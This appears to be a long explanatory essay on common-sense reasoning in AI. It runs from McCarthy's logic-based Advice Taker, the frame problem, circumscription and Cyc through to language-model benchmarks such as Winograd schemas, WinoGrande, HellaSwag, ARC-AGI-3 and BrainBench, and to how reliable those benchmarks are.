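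The main evidence for this suspicion comes from Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 scored 43.4 on it, statistically tied with Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5. Its improvement over Opus 4.8 was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on games of the same kind, although his tests can't identify what training data Anthropic used.

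The smaller gain on Witness is weak evidence by itself, because ARC-AGI-3's scoring can make a moderate improvement look large. It squares the efficiency ratio, so a model that halves its moves on a level can quadruple its score. The drop below Opus 4.8 is harder to explain this way, but it comes from a single game.

*ARC-AGI-3* warns that developers could raise scores by training on many similar games, and describes private games whose mechanics overlap little with the public ones. ARC Prize also watches the gap between public and semi-private scores for signs of overfitting. Sol did better on the public games, but the gap is currently difficult to interpret because the technical report describes the public games as easier, while ARC Prize's current testing policy describes them as harder.

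None of this shows how much practice Astra had. Unless some of the hidden games leaked, its score on them shows that what it learned carries over to games it hadn't seen. As with the grid puzzles, however, the score isn't adjusted for earlier practice. Many of the human testers had presumably played video games before, too.

### After Astra

Chollet said in the spring that rapid improvement on ARC-AGI-3 would represent real progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), as Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reports. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. When Astra came out, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might later see it as the model that marked AGI's arrival. ARC Prize calls the results a major milestone but says "we are not claiming that it is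 AGI", because the games are deterministic and have fixed rules and goals, unlike most of the real world.

EconoTimes (2026) was still reporting the same two Astra scores in late October. The 2026 contest, whose results are due in December, has a separate ARC-AGI-3 track that uses the fully private games. Entrants must publish their solutions to win money, so the track will test systems quite different from commercial models like Astra. The winning entry in a 2025 preview contest was a small image network that learned which actions would change the screen. It scored 12.58% on three hidden games, mostly by exploring them more efficiently than blind search would.

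ARC Prize says it is considering how its next benchmarks could measure open-ended innovation and AI systems' ability to improve themselves. Case and Danger already refer to an ARC-AGI-4 about open-ended innovation and sketch a design for extending AlexNot to it.

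## Common sense written as logic and databases

John McCarthy's 1959 paper on common sense proposed a program called the Advice Taker, which would store its knowledge as sentences of formal logic and decide what to do by deducing consequences from them. The program existed only on paper, but much of the later symbolic work on common sense followed the same plan. The plan's main attraction was that people could improve the program by telling it new facts, without knowing how it worked inside. McCarthy considered a program to have common sense if it could automatically deduce enough of the immediate consequences of what it knew and what people told it.

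### From the desk to the airport

In McCarthy's example, a man is sitting at his desk at home, his car is also at home, and he wants to go to the airport. Lifschitz, McCain and colleagues, in *Getting to the Airport*, reproduce the premises. Slightly simplified, they are:

- at(I, desk), at(desk, home), at(car, home), at(home, county), at(airport, county)
- If x is at y, and y is at z, then x is at z.
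- walkable(home), drivable(county)
- If two places are in a walkable area and I am at the first, I can walk to the second.
- If two places are in a drivable area, the car is at the first and I am at the car, I can drive to the second.
- If I go to a place, I am then at that place.

The plan follows in four steps:

| Step | Conclusion | Why |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | I can walk from the desk to the car | Both are at home, home is walkable, and I am at the desk |
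| 2 | After walking, I am at the car | The rule about going to a place |
| 3 | I can drive from home to the airport | Both are in the county, the county is drivable, and the car and I are at home |
| 4 | After driving, I am at the airport | The rule about going to a place |

General rules save a lot of writing. A list of every possible drive from one to another of 100 places in the county would have 9,900 entries. The program needs only the driving rule and each place's location.

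The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, in *Discussion of the Paper*, replied that the proposal belonged in a "Journal of Half-Baked Ideas". He pointed out that the man could take a taxi or cancel his flight, so "walk to your car" can't follow from the premises by sound deduction. Lifschitz and colleagues agree on this point and compare a plan to the solution of an equation, which satisfies the equation but isn't a logical consequence of it unless it is the only solution.

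Bar-Hillel mainly objected that a machine with millions of facts would have to pick out the few that mattered, and he doubted that any program could do this for every problem. McCarthy answered that he had meant the example as a way to study the reasoning, not as a practical problem. He thought that even an example this small contained the conceptual difficulties, and that adding complexity would be easy once researchers had solved them.

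About forty years later, Lifschitz and colleagues gave an updated version of the problem to a program called the causal calculator, which found the two-step plan. They had to include some very obvious facts, such as that the car doesn't fit beside the desk, which helps explain why the man can't drive from the airport straight back to his desk. They also chose all the premises by hand, and they admit that AI researchers had about as little to say about choosing relevant premises as in 1959. McCarthy was right that the small example contained hard problems that researchers could solve, but solving them did not answer Bar-Hillel's main objection.

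### What an action leaves unchanged

Step 3 in the table assumes that the car is still at home after the man has walked to it. None of the premises guarantees this, because they describe only how walking changes the man's location. The frame problem is how to state in logic what an action does not change without writing out a huge number of obvious facts.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates the problem with two rules: painting an object gives it a new colour, and moving an object gives it a new position. Suppose a red box is in the house, and someone paints it blue and then moves it to the garden. A program can deduce from these rules that the box is in the garden but not that it is blue, because neither rule excludes a change of colour during the move. The obvious remedy is to add two frame axioms, one stating that moving an object preserves its colour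 and the other that painting it preserves its position.

With 10 actions and 20 properties, there are 200 action-property pairs. If each action changes two properties, 20 pairs need a rule about the change and the other 180 need a frame axiom. With 1,000 actions and 5,000 properties, there are close to five million frame axioms.

A much shorter solution is the common-sense law of inertia, which is to assume that a property stays the same unless there is a reason to think otherwise. But this rule has an open-ended list of exceptions. For example, moving the box into a vat of paint does change its colour. Ordinary logic can't express such a rule, because adding a premise never invalidates a conclusion. A conclusion follows only if it is true in every situation that fits the premises, and a new premise can only rule out some of those situations.

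### Birds that fly and penguins that don't

Everyday knowledge is full of rules with exceptions. *Defaults* (Brachman and Levesque, 2005) gives the example that violins have four strings, which is generally true but not true of every violin, and nobody could list all the exceptions in advance. Defeasible reasoning means drawing a conclusion from such a rule and withdrawing it if new information counts against it. The standard example is concluding that Tweety flies because she is a bird, then withdrawing that conclusion after learning that she is a penguin.

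McCarthy's solution was circumscription. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* describes it, a program presumes that the situation contains as few oddities as its knowledge allows. Brachman and Levesque work through an example with two birds, Tweety and Chilly:

1. ∀x [Bird(x) ∧ ¬Ab(x) → Fly(x)]. Every bird that is not abnormal flies.
2. Bird(tweety). Tweety is a bird.
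3. Bird(chilly). Chilly is a bird.
4. ¬Fly(chilly). Chilly does not fly.
5. tweety ≠ chilly. They are different birds.

From lines 1, 3 and 4, ordinary logic can deduce that Chilly is abnormal. It can't deduce that Tweety flies, because she might be abnormal too. Circumscription adds one more step: of all the possible sets of abnormal birds that fit the facts, consider only the smallest. Now suppose the program learns that Tweety is a penguin and that penguins are birds that do not fly:

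| Abnormal birds | Before the news about Tweety | After it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Contradicts the facts | Contradicts the facts |
| Tweety only | Contradicts the facts | Contradicts the facts |
| Chilly only | Fits, and is the smallest set | Contradicts the facts |
| Tweety and Chilly | Fits, but is larger than necessary | Fits, and is the smallest set |

Before the news, the program treats Tweety as normal and concludes that she flies. Afterwards, the smallest set of abnormal things includes her, so the program withdraws that conclusion without anyone deleting or rewriting a line.

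The method has awkward side effects. Suppose the program is told from the start that penguins are birds that do not fly, but not whether Tweety is one. Every penguin is then abnormal, so a program that minimises the set of abnormal birds also minimises the set of penguins, and concludes that there are none except perhaps Chilly. A programmer can prevent this by not letting the minimisation change which birds are penguins. But then the program can conclude only that Tweety flies if she is not a penguin, and it cannot conclude by default that she isn't one. The programmer therefore has to decide case by case what the minimisation may change.

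Default logic, which Raymond Reiter published in 1980, builds exceptions into rules of inference. If a program can infer that something is a bird, and its flying is consistent with everything else the program believes, the program may infer that it flies. But these rules can conflict. Quakers are usually pacifists and Republicans usually are not, but Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican. Default logic allows two sets of beliefs about him, and a program must either pick one or leave open whether he was a pacifist. A programmer could add "unless he is a Republican" to the rule about Quakers, but Brachman and Levesque warn that this requires thinking through every possible interaction between the rules.

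Some conflicts between rules have a natural solution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) describes the specificity principle, by which a rule about penguins overrides a rule about birds because penguins are a kind of bird. It is less clear whether a penguin, as an abnormal bird, should still inherit wings. Circumscription also has a computational drawback, because the logic it uses has no complete procedure for finding everything that follows.

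The same ideas can express the law of inertia if a program treats every unexplained change as an abnormality. The Yale shooting problem, which Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott published in 1987, exposed a flaw in simple versions of this approach. Someone loads a gun, waits, and fires it at a man. The sensible conclusion is that the man dies, which requires one break in inertia because he stops being alive. In another version of events, the gun mysteriously becomes unloaded during the wait and the man survives. That also requires only one break, so minimising abnormalities gives no reason to prefer the sensible version.

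Later methods dealt with such cases, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers the technical frame problem more or less solved. A wider version, which philosophers took up in the 1980s, remains open. Suppose a robot takes a teacup out of a cupboard. It should update the position of the cup and any spoon in it, but it has no time to check every other fact it knows. Which changes matter also depends on the task. If the robot is making tea, it can now fill the cup, but if it is cleaning, the important change is that part of the shelf is clear.

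This is very close to Bar-Hillel's objection. Simon thought that rules triggered by cues could work like an index to an encyclopedia, and search engines now index billions of pages. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a search engine can find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins only after someone has decided that those two topics are relevant.

### Cyc

The largest attempt to write common sense down by hand is Cyc, which Doug Lenat started in 1984. Its name comes from "encyclopedia" (Davis and Marcus, 2015, *Commonsense Reasoning and Commonsense Knowledge in Artificial Intelligence*). Lenat's team originally planned to encode 400 articles from a one-volume encyclopedia, along with everything a reader would already need to know to understand them. They expected to need ten years but were still working on Cyc more than thirty years after they began.

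Most of the knowledge Cyc's developers wanted to capture is too obvious for an encyclopedia to print, such as that people who die stay dead and that you have to be near something to pick it up. The developers write these facts as logical sentences and group them into contexts called microtheories. A sentence needs to hold only within its own context, so Cyc can store "witches fly on broomsticks" in a context for fairy tales and "broomsticks do not fly" in one for ordinary physics.

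Cyc's inference engine combines the sentences to answer questions. A single general proof method would be far too slow for millions of sentences, so the developers wrote specialised methods. According to Brachman and Levesque, Cyc had more than 1,100 of these reasoning modules by 2019.

OpenCyc 4.0, a free version of Cyc from 2012, contained 239,000 concepts and about two million facts, most of them about which categories belong to larger ones. A larger version for researchers had 500,000 concepts and five million facts. Davis and Marcus list reported uses in refining web searches, answering questions and intelligence analysis. Lenat's company, Cycorp, has had military and medical clients.

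It is hard to tell how much common sense Cyc has. Davis and Marcus complained that nobody had published a systematic evaluation in three decades, although several organisations had carried out private ones. Outsiders also could not tell how much of Cyc covered everyday life and how much covered specialised subjects such as medical records or terrorism. The developers seem to have quietly abandoned the goal of encoding the 400 articles, and they published very few examples of Cyc's reasoning. Researchers who tried to use Cyc reported that it had over 20,000 microtheories, nested up to 50 levels deep, some of them almost empty.

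Lenat defended Cyc in a Communications of the ACM article from around 2020. He argued that most databases of common sense are too simple because they only link pairs of concepts. People easily follow five or more layers of belief, desire and expectation, and he said his team had needed a richer logic to represent these since the 1980s. He also said they had found about 1,000 ways to speed up inference, so that Cyc could do complicated reasoning in real time. His last argument was that a system based on logic gives the actual reasons for its conclusions, not a justification made up afterwards.

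The point about layers of belief addresses one of the problems Davis and Marcus raise. They discuss the scene in *The Godfather* where film producer Jack Woltz finds a severed horse's head in his bed. The viewer understands that Tom Hagen wanted Woltz to realise that Hagen could have him killed as easily as the horse. Davis and Marcus wrote that researchers did not know how to represent this scene fully, let alone automate the reasoning about it. If Cyc can handle such cases in general, Lenat's team solved a problem that most of the field regarded as open.

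The evidence for that is thin. In 2019 Lenat published examples of complex inferences about *Romeo and Juliet*, but Brachman and Levesque note that he supplied the question and limited what the system had to do with it. They compare such systems to calculators, because a person enters facts and presses a button, and the system has no goals of its own that depend on the answer. This objection is fair if common sense means using knowledge to decide what to do, as they define it. Even so, a system of this kind that could explain the plot of any film would be a remarkable achievement. The more serious weakness of Lenat's defence is that he gave no results outsiders could check. Yejin Choi, a computer scientist who works on common sense, said in the same article that other researchers can't easily assess Cyc because its projects are proprietary.

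### Common sense from volunteers

Open Mind Common Sense, a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, collected everyday facts from volunteers instead of experts. The volunteers typed short English sentences into a website. People can search these sentences, but programs can't easily reason with them. ConceptNet turned them into a network in which each link joins two words or phrases, as in "cake AtLocation oven" or "person Desires eat". A program queries the network by picking a concept and a relation and looking up what is at the other end, or by following several links in a row.

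Ordinary people were a fairly good source of simple facts. Davis and Marcus queried a crowdsourced database for things made of wood. The top ten answers included paper, tables, chairs and pencils, and only one ("tree be plant") made no sense. A system that extracted facts automatically from web pages returned 258 answers to the same query, and its top 20 included "this one" and "all".

Reasoning with ConceptNet's links is much harder. In a small piece of the network, Davis and Marcus found links that always hold (eating involves swallowing) beside others that hold only occasionally (a person is at a restaurant), with nothing to distinguish them. The links also don't show that a cake can't be in the oven and be eaten at the same time. The word "cook" stands for both a job and an activity. Both "cook" and "cake" are linked to satisfying hunger, so a robot that relied on these links to feed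 its owner might treat a chef as food.

Some of these faults come from the format. ConceptNet can record that a restaurant is used for satisfying hunger and for making money, but a link between two concepts has no room for the fact that the customers get the food and the owner gets the money. In logic, one extra argument is enough:

UsedFor(restaurant, satisfy hunger, customer)

UsedFor(restaurant, make money, owner)

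Professional knowledge engineers could repair ConceptNet in this way, but Davis and Marcus expected the cost to be enormous, and they doubted that volunteers could learn to make such distinctions reliably. Choi defends the informal approach by arguing that natural language can express far more than logical notation. Cyc's notation supports precise reasoning but requires experts to write it, while ConceptNet is easy to extend but often too vague to reason with.

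### What explicit rules do well and where they fail

Within a well-understood subject, explicit rules give exact answers that a person can check. Suppose a program is given the facts that Mozart was born before Beethoven and died at a younger age. It can infer that Mozart died first, because a person's year of death is the year of birth plus the age at death, and both are smaller for Mozart. The program does not need the dates, and the same reasoning works for any two people. Davis and Marcus regard reasoning about time as largely solved, and they report similar success with categories, simple actions, and questions about whether a quantity will rise or fall.

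Coverage is a much bigger problem. A robot waiter should not serve wine in a glass with a dead cockroach in it, but this rule is unlikely to appear in any database. Davis and Marcus think common sense consists largely of such cases, which are individually rare but together very common. If so, adding the most frequent facts first will bring quick progress that then slows down. A half-finished database would also be much less than half as useful as a complete one, which makes such projects hard to fund.

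More general rules would cover more cases, but it is hard to know how general to make them. Anyone can see that sticking a pin into a carrot makes a hole in the carrot and not in the pin. A rule about sharp objects and softer ones would also cover nails in wood and spades in soil. But it would give a misleading answer for a pin in water, where the hole closes immediately, and it is unclear whether the rule applies to a finger pushed through a knitted mitten. This is the problem of abstraction again, since someone has to decide which cases are alike. In Cyc, people made that decision in advance for millions of sentences.

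Translating ordinary language into logical form was another obstacle. By 2015, programs could reason well about dates, but they could not reliably work out when the events in a news story had happened, because writers often leave readers to infer the order.

### Language models as translators

Language models are much better at reading ordinary text, so some developers use one to translate a question into logic and pass the result to a solver, a program that derives what follows. If the solver reports an error, the language model can revise its translation and try again. For the question about the two composers, it might write:

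1. birth(Mozart) < birth(Beethoven)
2. age(Mozart) < age(Beethoven)
3. For every person, death = birth + age
4. Is death(Mozart) < death(Beethoven)?

The solver adds the first two lines together, applies the third and answers yes. The third line was not in the question, so the language model has to supply it from what it learned in training. Cyc's developers did this job by hand, but the model does it only for the facts that this question needs. This partly answers Bar-Hillel, because the model also chooses which premises are relevant. A person can read the premises it chose but can't see how it selected them.

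The solver reasons exactly, but the language model can still make mistakes when it translates a question into formulas. If it misreads "died younger" as "died later", the formulas are still syntactically valid, and the solver will derive a wrong answer from them without reporting an error. A program for a grid puzzle has to reproduce the example outputs, which exposes many mistakes, but a single question in English usually comes with no examples to test the translation on. The chance of a mistake also grows with the number of formulas. If a problem needs ten formulas and the model has an independent 95% chance of getting each one right, all ten will be right only about 60% of the time.

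Rules with exceptions are particularly risky to translate into logic. If a language model translates "birds fly" as "all birds fly", the result is a contradiction once the facts include a penguin that cannot fly, and in classical logic every statement follows from a contradiction. The model can avoid this by writing default rules for a solver that accepts them, but it must also specify which exceptions to allow and which rule takes priority when two conflict.

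## Common sense in language models

A language model can also answer a common-sense question directly, without translating it into logic. It can learn the everyday knowledge this requires during training, because such knowledge makes some words easier to predict. After "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because the suitcase is too", a model that assigns a higher probability to "small" has a lower error than one that favours "big". Training therefore strengthens whatever helps the model predict such sentences, including ones about coats in drawers and sofas in lifts. The result could be knowledge about size, or only a large collection of wording patterns.

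### Choosing the likelier sentence

The trophy sentence comes from the Winograd Schema Challenge, which Hector Levesque (Brachman's co-author) proposed in 2010 as a better test of machine intelligence than the Turing test. A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ in only a word or two, and the difference changes what a pronoun refers to:

- The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big.
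- The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too small.

The tester picks one sentence from each pair at random and asks what "it" refers to. Any clue that doesn't depend on the changed word is useless. For example, a program that always picks the nearest noun gets one sentence right and the other wrong, so it averages 50%, the same as guessing. Levesque also excluded pairs that simple word association could solve. A sentence about a racing car passing a school bus because "it" was going so fast would not qualify, since "racing car" and "fast" often occur together.

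Trinh and Le (2018), in *A Simple Method for Commonsense Reasoning*, replaced the pronoun with each candidate in turn and compared the probabilities that a language model gave to the results. They tried two scores:

full score = P(words before) × P(candidate | words before) × P(words after | words before and candidate)

partial score = P(words after | words before and candidate)

The words before the pronoun are the same for both candidates, so their probability makes no difference to the choice. Here are the other two factors, with invented numbers:

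| Last word | Candidate | P(candidate) | P("is too" + last word) | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| big | the trophy | 2% | 0.6% | 0.012% |
| big | the suitcase | 5% | 0.3% | 0.015% |
| small | the trophy | 2% | 0.1% | 0.002% |
| small | the suitcase | 5% | 0.8% | 0.040% |

The full score is higher for the suitcase both times, because this model assigns "the suitcase" a higher probability before it reaches the word that determines the answer. The partial score excludes that probability and gives the right answer for both sentences.

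On the standard set of 273 sentences, Trinh and Le got 56.4% from one model with partial scoring and 53.8% with full scoring. Fourteen models together reached 63.7%, up from the previous best of 52.8%. In 97 of 133 sentences, the word that distinguishes the pair was one of the two words that most favoured the right candidate, so the models were often responding to the right part of the sentence. However, four of the fourteen had an advantage because they were trained on web pages chosen for overlapping with the wording of the test questions, though not the answers.

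Saba (2018), in *Is there a 'Simple' Machine Learning Method for Commonsense Reasoning?*, argued that data-driven methods could not be serious models of the reasoning needed to understand language. Language models were scoring 90% within about a year.

### How the challenge fell

*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022), co-written by several of the challenge's creators, describes the only contest, held in 2016. The best of six systems scored 58% on a preliminary round of pronoun questions. Most of the others relied on explicit knowledge, but their developers had supplied only the facts needed for the published examples, and the systems did no better than chance on new ones. A later symbolic program could solve 84.2% of the schemas if people prepared the sentences and background knowledge by hand, but fewer than half if software processed the sentences.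 As with the airport problem, the deduction was easier than preparing the input for it.

Kocijan's own system reached 72.5% in May 2019, and another team reached 90.1% that November. People score about 92% on schemas of this kind.

Kocijan and colleagues do not think this solved common sense, partly because some schemas were flawed. In 37 of the 273 sentences, word association is enough to find the answer, as when a tree crashes through a roof and the owner has to get "it" repaired. But these flaws can't explain much of the score. A system that scores 90.1% answers about 246 sentences correctly. Even if those include all 37 flawed ones, it solved 209 of the other 236, or 89%.

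Contamination is a more serious worry, because the schemas had been on the web since about 2011. But the researchers had kept some schemas unpublished, and in June 2019 a system scored 89% on a test made from these, so memorised answers are unlikely to be the main explanation. Developers had also trained many of the best systems on thousands of similar pronoun problems. When other researchers corrected for lax scoring, flawed items and this kind of training, performance dropped significantly.

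The broadest objection is that a system trained to resolve pronouns may be able to use its knowledge only for pronouns. A person who knows that a big thing won't fit into a small container can use this to understand a story, pack a car or pour milk into a bottle. Some models that chose the right noun could not pick the right explanation for their choice. The objection is a good argument that the challenge was too narrow to establish common sense, but it doesn't show that the models had none. It also has less force against general-purpose models such as GPT-3, which scored 88.3% without special training on schemas.

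Douglas Hofstadter, the co-creator of Copycat, predicted in a 2011 email to Ernest Davis that engineers would find clever tricks for this one kind of sentence without making progress on understanding. Davis and his co-authors now say Hofstadter was right. They had assumed that because people resolve these pronouns with common sense, a machine would have to do so too.

### A larger and harder set

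Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), in *WinoGrande*, tried to rescue the format. They paid online workers to write tens of thousands of new problems, each with a blank in place of the pronoun, and had other workers check them. They then removed the problems that a simple statistical pattern could solve:

1. A neural network turned each problem into a list of numbers.
2. The software trained 64 very simple classifiers on random samples of 10,000 problems, using only those numbers, and had them predict the answers to the rest.
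3. It discarded up to 500 problems that the classifiers got right at least 75% of the time.
4. It repeated the last two steps until fewer than 500 problems qualified for removal.

About 12,000 of the 47,000 problems remained after filtering. In one that was removed, a monkey played with balls but ignored blocks because he found "them" exciting. A solver can match the positive word "exciting" to the balls, which are the object described positively. In one that was kept, Robert woke up at nine and Samuel at six, so "he" had less time to get ready for school.

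The filter has its own drawbacks. Some people would call it common sense that monkeys play with exciting things, and the classifiers can't distinguish that knowledge from a shortcut. The filter also often removed one sentence of a pair and left the other. Kocijan and colleagues found that 56% of the remaining problems have no twin, so these problems are no longer protected against clues that don't depend on the changed word. Some problems are also plainly bad. In one, the question is whether the tables or the tablecloths were square, but the text already states that a waiter could not cover round tables with square tablecloths.

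| Year | System | Original 273 sentences | WinoGrande |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2018 | Fourteen language models together | 63.7% | – |
| 2019 | RoBERTa, trained on WinoGrande | 90.1% | 79.1% |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 88.3% | 77.7% |
| 2021 | UNICORN, trained on WinoGrande and other common-sense tests | – | 91% |
| 2023 | GPT-4, shown a few examples | – | 87.5% |
| – | People | about 92% | 94% |

The GPT-4 figure comes from *WinoWhat* (2025), which introduces a reworded version of WinoGrande. WinoGrande lowered the best score by 11 points, but systems regained those points in about two years. UNICORN scored higher than GPT-4 despite being much less capable in general, probably because it had been trained on the same kind of problem.

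### Answering without the question

In HellaSwag, another popular benchmark from 2019, a model is given the start of an everyday scene or a set of instructions and must pick the right ending from four options. The right ending comes from a video caption or the website WikiHow. An early GPT model wrote the wrong ones, and software kept those that other models were least able to reject. *HellaSwag* (2019) recommended that benchmarks keep evolving this way as models improve, but most developers kept using the original.

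Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025), in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, deleted the start of each scene and gave ten models only the possible endings. On average, 68% of the models' choices stayed the same. Replacing the start with "Lorem ipsum" filler had a similar effect. For 18% of the questions, all ten models could pick the correct ending without seeing the start of the scene, and for 75%, at least one model could.

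Many of the wrong endings are easy to spot. In one, for example, the recommended seats are made of "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl". Chizhov and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash annotate all 10,042 questions in the public validation set, and compared a sample with human annotations. According to Gemini's annotations, 85% of the questions had implausible wrong endings, and 69% of the sets of wrong endings had bad grammar or typing errors.

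A model that can pick the right ending without seeing the question will usually pick it with the question too, so the 68% figure can make the question seem less important than it is. The scores are easier to interpret. Qwen 2.5, with 32 billion parameters, got about 84% with the question and 62% without it, where guessing would give 25%. It therefore kept almost two-thirds of its advantage over guessing when it had nothing to apply common sense to. Contamination is probably not the main cause, because models often gave the same wrong answers with and without the question.

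The same problem affects PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge with two options per question. Google's Gemma 3 scored 86% with the questions and 77% without them. WinoGrande passed this check. Its options are single words or names, and without the sentence Gemma's score fell to 50%, the score expected from guessing.

Davis surveyed more than 100 common-sense benchmarks in 2023 and found quality problems throughout. His online collection had grown to 157 benchmarks by the time he and Kocijan wrote their history, and almost none of them let the system answer in its own words.

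### Whether the scores predict anything

A flawed benchmark could still be useful if the models that do well on it also do well on other tasks that need common sense. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) tested this in August with 23 open-weight models from six families. They ran each model on the original and repaired versions of WinoGrande, HellaSwag, PIQA and a test of social situations. They then ran the models on eight other tasks, including recognising sarcasm, understanding indirect requests, and TRIP, which requires tracking how actions change physical objects.

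In a comparison of 23 language models, the top three on a common-sense benchmark and the top three on another task had, on average, at most about one model in common. A model's rank typically shifted by six places between the two. A developer who picked a model by its score on HellaSwag, a common-sense benchmark, would often pick the wrong one for a different task.

Some of the agreement that did exist could mean that stronger models do better on all kinds of tests. Gevers and Daelemans therefore adjusted for each model's size, its family, and its scores on tests of grammar, mathematics and science, and none of the correlations remained statistically significant. With only 23 models, though, the adjusted analysis could easily have missed a real effect.

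The last test was to predict the scores of a whole family of models from those of the other five families. Size and the non-common-sense tests alone predicted accuracy on a false-belief task worse than assuming that every model would get the average score. With the common-sense benchmarks added, the predictions accounted for 48% of the variation on that task and 45% on TRIP. Scores on sarcasm and emotional reactions remained unpredictable. The benchmarks therefore help predict performance on a narrow set of tasks, and these were rarely the tasks their labels would suggest. Social benchmarks did not reliably predict social tasks better than physical benchmarks did.

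Repairing the benchmarks didn't make them better predictors. The models' ranking on WinoGrande had a correlation of 0.88 with their ranking on false beliefs, compared with 0.35 for the reworded *WinoWhat*. Gevers and Daelemans report this result even though it counts against WinoWhat, which they helped to create. The study covers models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, none of them a leading commercial system, and some of the tasks had very few questions (31 in one case).

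### Walk or sail

Newer tests use questions that are easy for people but contain a misleading cue. The company Opper AI asked 53 models whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash, and most of them recommended walking. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) extended the idea to 100 questions in 20 categories, each built around a different trap. SimpleBench, an older test with the same purpose, uses broader categories of spatial, temporal and social reasoning.

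In one BrainBench question, someone needs to get a boat repaired at a dock 100 metres along the shore and must choose between walking and sailing there. The distance is a misleading cue. In most text about going somewhere 100 metres away, only the person has to get there, so walking is good advice. Here the boat has to be at the dock to be repaired, so the expected answer is to sail.

A program like McCarthy's would not make this mistake if its goal were at(boat, dock), because its walking rule changes only the walker's location. But someone has to realise that the goal is at(boat, dock) and not at(I, dock). Language models normally handle that sort of interpretation well, but here they get it wrong.

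Tang ran each question several times in separate conversations, and another language model marked the answers:

| Model | Correct answers | Questions right every time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6, extended thinking | 80.3% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.3% | 71% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76.7% | 69% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.3% | 58% |
| GPT-5.4, extended thinking | 74.0% | 64% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.7% | 63% |
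| GPT-4o | 39.7% | 27% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 39.7% | 24% |

The boat question belongs to one of the two hardest categories, where the models averaged 40%. GPT-4o got none of these questions right, and the best model got 73%.

Extended thinking, which lets a model write a chain of thought before answering, raised accuracy by about three percentage points. This is weak evidence of an effect because the number of answers is small. The paper describes ten runs per question, but its totals of 300 answers per model imply three, so the gain is only nine more correct answers for Claude Opus and ten for GPT-5.4. The results for single categories are even less reliable. In the boat category, GPT-5.4 got two more answers right out of 15 with extended thinking, and Claude Opus got one fewer.

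The scores also don't show how often models fail in ordinary use, because Tang based the categories on mistakes models were already known to make. He intended the questions to be trivially easy for people but did not test any people on them. Some have debatable answers. For example, a boat that needs repair may not be safe to sail, and a sensible owner might walk over first to ask whether the dock has space. All eight models failed the same three questions on every run. Tang considers these failures shared blind spots, but some of the three could be bad questions.

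The improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4 also suggests that findings about such failures can go out of date quickly. The newest models Tang tested, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, are several releases old, so their scores don't establish that systems such as GPT-6 Astra would still tell the owner to walk.

### What somebody else believes

Much of everyday common sense is about people. Psychologists use false-belief tasks to test whether children understand that someone else can be wrong. Here is an invented example of one type, the unexpected-contents task. Maya finds a closed tin labelled "biscuits". The tin is full of buttons, but she has never seen inside it. What does she think it contains?

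The answer is biscuits. A solver can work this out by separating what the story says about the tin from what Maya has had a chance to learn, but it can also get the answer right by always repeating the label. A tester can detect this shortcut with a small change to the story, such as making the tin out of clear glass or having Maya fill it herself the day before. In either case, Maya knows that it contains buttons, so a solver that repeats the label is wrong.

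*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) reviews several studies that made small changes of this sort. GPT-3 mostly failed even the standard tasks. GPT-4 struggled with them, and its performance dropped sharply after minor rewording. GPT-4o and o1-mini, an early reasoning model, could solve many of the standard versions, but simple changes still led to errors. Models also did much worse than people in tests where beliefs change during a conversation.

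These results are strong evidence that passing the standard task does not prove a model can reason about beliefs. They are weaker evidence that models differ from people unless people also take the altered versions, since a hurried reader might miss the word "glass" too. The survey appeared in February 2026, but the newest models it names in this discussion date from 2024.

In the more recent August benchmark study, the false-belief task was one of the two tasks that the common-sense benchmarks predicted best, but questions on algebra, logic and college mathematics also predicted it. Success with false beliefs in those 23 models therefore seems to depend at least partly on general ability, not only on a separate social skill. Gevers and Daelemans also suggest that the task resembles ordinary benchmarks, because the model chooses the option that fits a situation it has been following.

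### Missing knowledge or unused knowledge

When a model's answer is to leave the boat behind, the model may lack the knowledge that a repair requires the boat to be there, since people rarely write down what everyone already knows, as Cyc's developers found. Or it may have the knowledge but not use it, because the familiar wording about a short distance leads to a different answer. Tang favours the second explanation. Song and colleagues describe a similar but more general weakness, that language models often stick to learned patterns when the situation changes, whereas people can suppress a habitual response.

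For the boat question, unused knowledge seems more likely. A model that can discuss boat maintenance has probably learned that mechanics need access to the boat. Tang reports no test of this, but an easy one would be to ask, in a new conversation, where a boat has to be while the dock's mechanics repair it. A model that answers correctly but still recommends walking has the knowledge and isn't using it.

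The variation between runs offers some indirect evidence that the models have some of the relevant knowledge. If Tang ran each question three times, Claude Haiku's totals imply that it gave both right and wrong answers to at least 25 of the 100 questions. A model that completely lacked the relevant knowledge could get such questions right only by luck, although luck is a real possibility when there are only two options, such as walking and sailing.

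Missing knowledge is a more plausible explanation for the other category that averaged 40%, questions about what someone can see from a particular place. These questions require working out where things are relative to each other, and text may be a poor way to learn that. Even the best model got only two-thirds of them right, and extended thinking made almost no difference.

The two explanations call for different remedies. More training data could supply missing facts, but if a model already has them, asking it to list what needs to be where before it answers may be enough. Developers could also train models on many questions like the one about the car wash, but this might only teach them to bring the vehicle every time. A twin question in the style of Levesque's schemas would reveal that habit, such as one where the owner is going to the same dock only to pay the repair bill and should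 therefore walk.

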